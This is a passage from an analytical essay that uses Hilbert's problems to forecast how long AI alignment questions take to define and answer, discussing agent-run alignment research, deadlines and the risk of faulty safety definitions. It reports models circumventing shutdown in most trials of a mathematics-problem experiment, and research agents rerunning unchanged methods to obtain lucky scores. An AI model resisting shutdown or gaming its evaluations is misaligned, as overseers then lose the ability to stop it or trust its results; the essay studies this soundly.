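In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

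The study had no group of agents working without a target, so it does not measure how much the target contributed, but its other results give some indication. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The choice of tests mattered a lot. When the agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so each failure had several tests that approached it from different angles. People had already done much of the work of defining the problem by choosing and validating those tests, and the agents had no target for failures that no test covers.

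Agents could still cheat even when the target was exact. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Researchers have also made part of corrigibility measurable. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The stronger instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind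 later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test.

On this measure, part of the problem went very quickly from a definition to a near-complete remedy. But Thorstad points out that the models in the experiment were not doing anything harmful and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt their task. He regards the results as weak evidence about whether people could shut down a system about to cause a catastrophe. As with continuous functions in the thirteenth problem, researchers may have settled a version other than the one people care about most.

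Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such speed will extend to fuzzy tasks. Developers train research agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, and many of their papers could then look like independent confirmation. In the worked example, the 2026 evidence is therefore stronger support for a shorter time to answer than for a shorter time to definition.

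### Does alignment need a theorem?

One objection to using Hilbert's list is that alignment may need working engineering more than proof. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found depends on a theorem. If developers can make systems safe by testing and repairing them, we cannot predict when systems will be corrigible by forecasting when someone will prove a result about corrigibility.

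Davidson's preferred comparison for AGI would suit this view better. He looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and found a median completion time of 75 years across 11 examples, which is not obviously faster than mathematics. The median is also probably too short because the examples are all successes, a bias Davidson tried to correct for.

In Muehlhauser's account of causation, an exact version of the problem came first, then a theorem, then engineering. If alignment needs the same three steps and each takes 35 years on average, the chance of finishing within ten years is 0.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two steps.

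The objection is convincing for failures that developers can safely provoke and measure, but less so for the most dangerous ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Developers then need some other reason to trust it. They still have to state what they are claiming about the system and what would count as evidence, even though that reason need not be a theorem.

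### Deadlines

Hilbert's problems had no deadline. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes the philosophical work behind safe AI as "philosophy with a deadline". An answer is of little use if it arrives after developers have built a dangerous system.

A forecaster can include a deadline even without knowing its date. Suppose it has a constant chance of arriving each year and is 10 years away on average. With an average time to definition of 35 years, the chance that the definition comes first is 10/(10 + 35), or 22 per cent. The answer then has to beat the deadline too, which has the same chance:

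(10/45) × (10/45) ≈ 5 per cent

If answering is ten times faster, the result is 16 per cent, and if defining is as well, it is 55 per cent.

The more serious difficulty is that a deadline changes how people behave. It may attract researchers and money that Hilbert's problems never had, which would shorten both waits. It may also push them to accept a poor definition because it is the only one available. Hilbert's list contains no case from which to estimate either effect. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) concludes that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive, diminishing returns, and the likelihood that more people will work on the risk later are all reasons to do more of the work early.

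### A changing system

The equations in Hilbert's tenth problem were the same in 1970 as in 1900, but AI developers replace their systems every few months. Chen and colleagues expect that the tests will need revising for each model, because they become easier as models become more capable. Bowkis and colleagues add that a more capable system also has more ways to be misaligned, so there are more properties to test for.

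A theorem about every agent that meets certain assumptions does not go out of date in this way. Thornley's theorem will still be true of such agents in 2036. But somebody has to check whether each new system meets the assumptions, and this may be the hard part.

For measured failures, the sixth problem is a better comparison than the tenth, because physics changed while mathematicians were axiomatizing it. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that an answer will hold for the systems in use on a given date, which is lower than the chance that someone will have found an answer for some system by then.

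### The cost of a wrong restatement

Dulac's faulty proof and the wrong answer to the twenty-first problem slowed research for decades but did little other harm. If developers release a system because it satisfies a faulty definition of safety, the system could cause harm before anyone finds the fault. Bowkis and colleagues see this as the main difference between alignment and most sciences, where researchers correct errors by trying things and seeing them fail.

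Muehlhauser gives *Solomonoff induction* as an example of how a restatement can leave something out. It is a mathematical rule for predicting what comes next in a sequence of data, giving more weight to patterns that a short program can produce. Some very sophisticated thinkers claimed that it solved the old problem of how to learn from experience. He thinks it doesn't quite, for subtle reasons. He also thinks people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than philosophy into mathematics.

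This objection affects how one uses a forecast more than the forecast itself. Anyone who plans to release a system relying on an answer should use the strict rule and add time for other people to look for faults in the definition. The record is useful here because it includes accepted answers that later failed. A proof checker might have exposed the gap in Plemelj's argument much sooner, but it could not determine whether a definition of honesty leaves out something important.

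### How much weight to give the list

The best reason to use Hilbert's list is that a forecaster needs some starting point, and few other records follow vague questions from a fixed date and keep the ones nobody answered. Forecasts based on famous conjectures leave out the time it takes to define a question, because a conjecture enters the sample only after somebody has stated it. Three of the four alignment questions graded above have not yet been precisely defined. The two-step calculation is useful even if the 35-year figure is badly wrong, because answering a question quickly helps less if defining it takes a long time.

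The best reason to disregard the list is that almost everything that determined how long its problems took to resolve has changed. A few mathematicians at a time worked on most of the problems, they had no computers for the first half-century, and no company's product depended on the result. The dates are also uncertain. Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) says it is difficult to tell whether many of the problems are resolved or still open. One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's model, calls the model "useless" and argues that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial with a probability of success.

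That criticism is too strong for a precise question, where people can at least agree on whether a year's work has produced an answer. It has more force for a question such as how to find out what a model knows, because nobody can yet say what a successful trial would look like. For such questions, the case against using the list's actual waiting times outweighs the case for it. A forecaster who starts from 35 years should abandon that figure as soon as there is direct evidence, such as rival research groups starting to use the same definition.
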